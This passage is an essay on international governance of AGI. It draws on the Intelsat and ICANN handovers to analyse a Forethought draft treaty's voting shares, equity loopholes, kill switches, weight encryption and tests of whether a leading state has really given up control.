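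Washington accepted that it would later lose control of Intelsat, the international satellite system, in exchange for speed and early influence. It wanted a quick success in the space race and a system that served poor countries as well as rich ones. Early influence mattered because the most important choice, the type of satellite, would come first. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans accepted weak terms in 1964 in return for a promise to renegotiate. Talks opened in 1969, and the new terms took effect in 1973. Members privatised Intelsat in 2001, when competition had grown and Washington no longer had a Cold War reason to support it.

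The United States also kept what it considered vital. It ran its military satellites separately, and no other Western country could launch a large satellite. When France and West Germany asked it to launch their Symphonie satellites, it insisted that the satellites not compete commercially with Intelsat. This condition helped persuade European governments to build their own rocket, Ariane.

Sharing AGI would be harder than sharing satellites because its military uses matter far more. Forethought notes that the United States also depends more on allies for AI than it did for satellites, since it needs chips from Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands. That gives the allies more bargaining power now, but they would lose much of it once the United States had enough chips or could make its own. A state that expected its lead to grow would also have no reason to give up later control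 for early influence. If it had promised to renegotiate, it would enter the talks stronger than before.

### The internet's address book

The United States gave up its oversight of the internet's naming and addressing systems on 1 October 2016. Since 1998, a Californian nonprofit, ICANN, had kept the master list of top-level domains, such as .com and .fr, and distributed blocks of numerical addresses. It did so under contract to the Commerce Department, which approved changes to the master list. A 1998 government white paper had set a deadline of September 2000 for ending this oversight, so the handover was 16 years late.

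Pressure grew in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. ICANN and other technical bodies called for all governments to take part on an equal footing. In March 2014 the Commerce Department announced it would let the contract lapse if the internet's users and engineers produced an acceptable plan. The plan had to keep the system secure and open without putting other governments in charge. Two years later, the users and engineers proposed giving ICANN's own community the power to reject the organization's budgets and remove its directors.

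The transfer nearly failed. Congress twice forbade the department to spend money on it, Senator Ted Cruz campaigned against it, and four states sued. On the last day of the contract, a federal judge in Texas refused to stop the transfer.

The United States gave up very little power. The master list works only because network operators choose to use it, and they could switch to another if the United States abused its position. Formal control therefore brought few benefits, and it gave Russia, China and others an argument for moving the task to a United Nations agency. A superintelligence would not depend on voluntary users, so its owner could impose decisions on countries that rejected them.

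The United States also kept some influence. ICANN is still based in California and subject to the state's courts. In 2018 the Commerce Department asked the public whether it should "unwind" the transfer, but did not try to. In 2020 California's attorney general urged ICANN to block the sale of the organisation that runs .org, and ICANN blocked it two weeks later.

### How to design a handover

The most concrete design is a draft treaty in Forethought's research note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which borrows heavily from Intelsat. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would stop training frontier models outside the joint project. China could join later, and countries that stayed out but followed the rules would receive a share of the profits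 and a promise to respect their sovereignty.

Forethought wants the founders to agree before anyone has a decisive advantage, because they can still bargain then. The allies could offer money, talent and a secure supply of chips, or threaten to withhold chipmaking machines. An already dominant state could ignore most of these threats. Forethought also openly acknowledges that the plan would let the United States entrench its lead. For China, the immediate change might be small, from American dominance to dominance by an American-led coalition.

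The first terms would be temporary, and members would agree on permanent ones within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. An expert committee could decide when AGI had arrived, and therefore when the five years began. The draft does not list the committee's appointment among the major decisions, so the United States might choose who sits on it. The draft also doesn't specify what happens if the talks fail. If the temporary terms continued, the leader would benefit from delaying an agreement.

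An automatic reduction would remove that incentive. If the American share of the votes started at 52% and fell by two percentage points a year, the United States would lose its majority after one year. After ten years it would have 32%, too little to block a two-thirds vote on its own. Other members would not need American consent at each step, although they would still need the United States to obey the results.

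In Forethought's draft, the United States holds 52% of the equity and the other founders share 15%. Another 10% is for countries that keep the rules, and the remaining 23% is for sale to other countries and companies. Votes are proportional to equity. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. Major decisions, such as changing the AI's goals or releasing a model, need two thirds.

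Because companies can buy equity but can't vote, the United States could gain the power to make even major decisions alone. If companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%. The note's summary prevents this by also requiring the consent of two thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, but the draft treaty omits that condition. Requiring two thirds of all equity, including shares without votes, would also prevent it.

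Forethought would fix each country's voting weight in advance. If votes were allocated by population, a country could gain power by creating millions of digital citizens. If every country had one vote, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. But fixed weights become unfair as real populations change, so members would need a method of revising them that nobody could exploit.

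Half the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding member would have kill switches for the data centres. Engineers would encrypt the AI's weights and divide them among the founders, and unlocking them would require at least two thirds of the founders to agree.

Encryption protects a stored model better than one in use. Chips need the weights in readable form to run the model, so American officials might copy the weights from a data centre on American soil unless the hardware kept them hidden. Soldiers could also disconnect the kill switches before anyone pressed them. If any one founder could shut down everything, a single government could disable the monitoring that keeps rival programmes in check. Requiring two or three founders to act together would reduce that danger but make a sudden American seizure harder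 to stop.

**Tests of reversal.** Treaties and voting rules can't prove that a former leader has given up control. Other members need to know how long it would take to regain sole control, and whether they could notice and respond in less time. If it needs six months and they need nine, they still depend on its goodwill. Several exercises could help them find out:

- Members switch off every data centre on the former leader's soil for a week and see whether the rest can keep the monitoring running.
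- A team of experts tries to retake the system, using only the people, chips and keys that the former leader still has.
- The others outvote the former leader on something it cares about, and check that its armed forces and companies comply.

Forethought leaves open whether anyone could enforce such commitments against a member that gained a decisive strategic advantage. The exercises would be most useful before a member gained that advantage, while a failed test could still lead to changes. A former leader could also keep its commitments in small matters while waiting to break them in a large one. Members should run the same exercises against the new institution, because officials with enough force to stop the United States could use it to rule everyone else.
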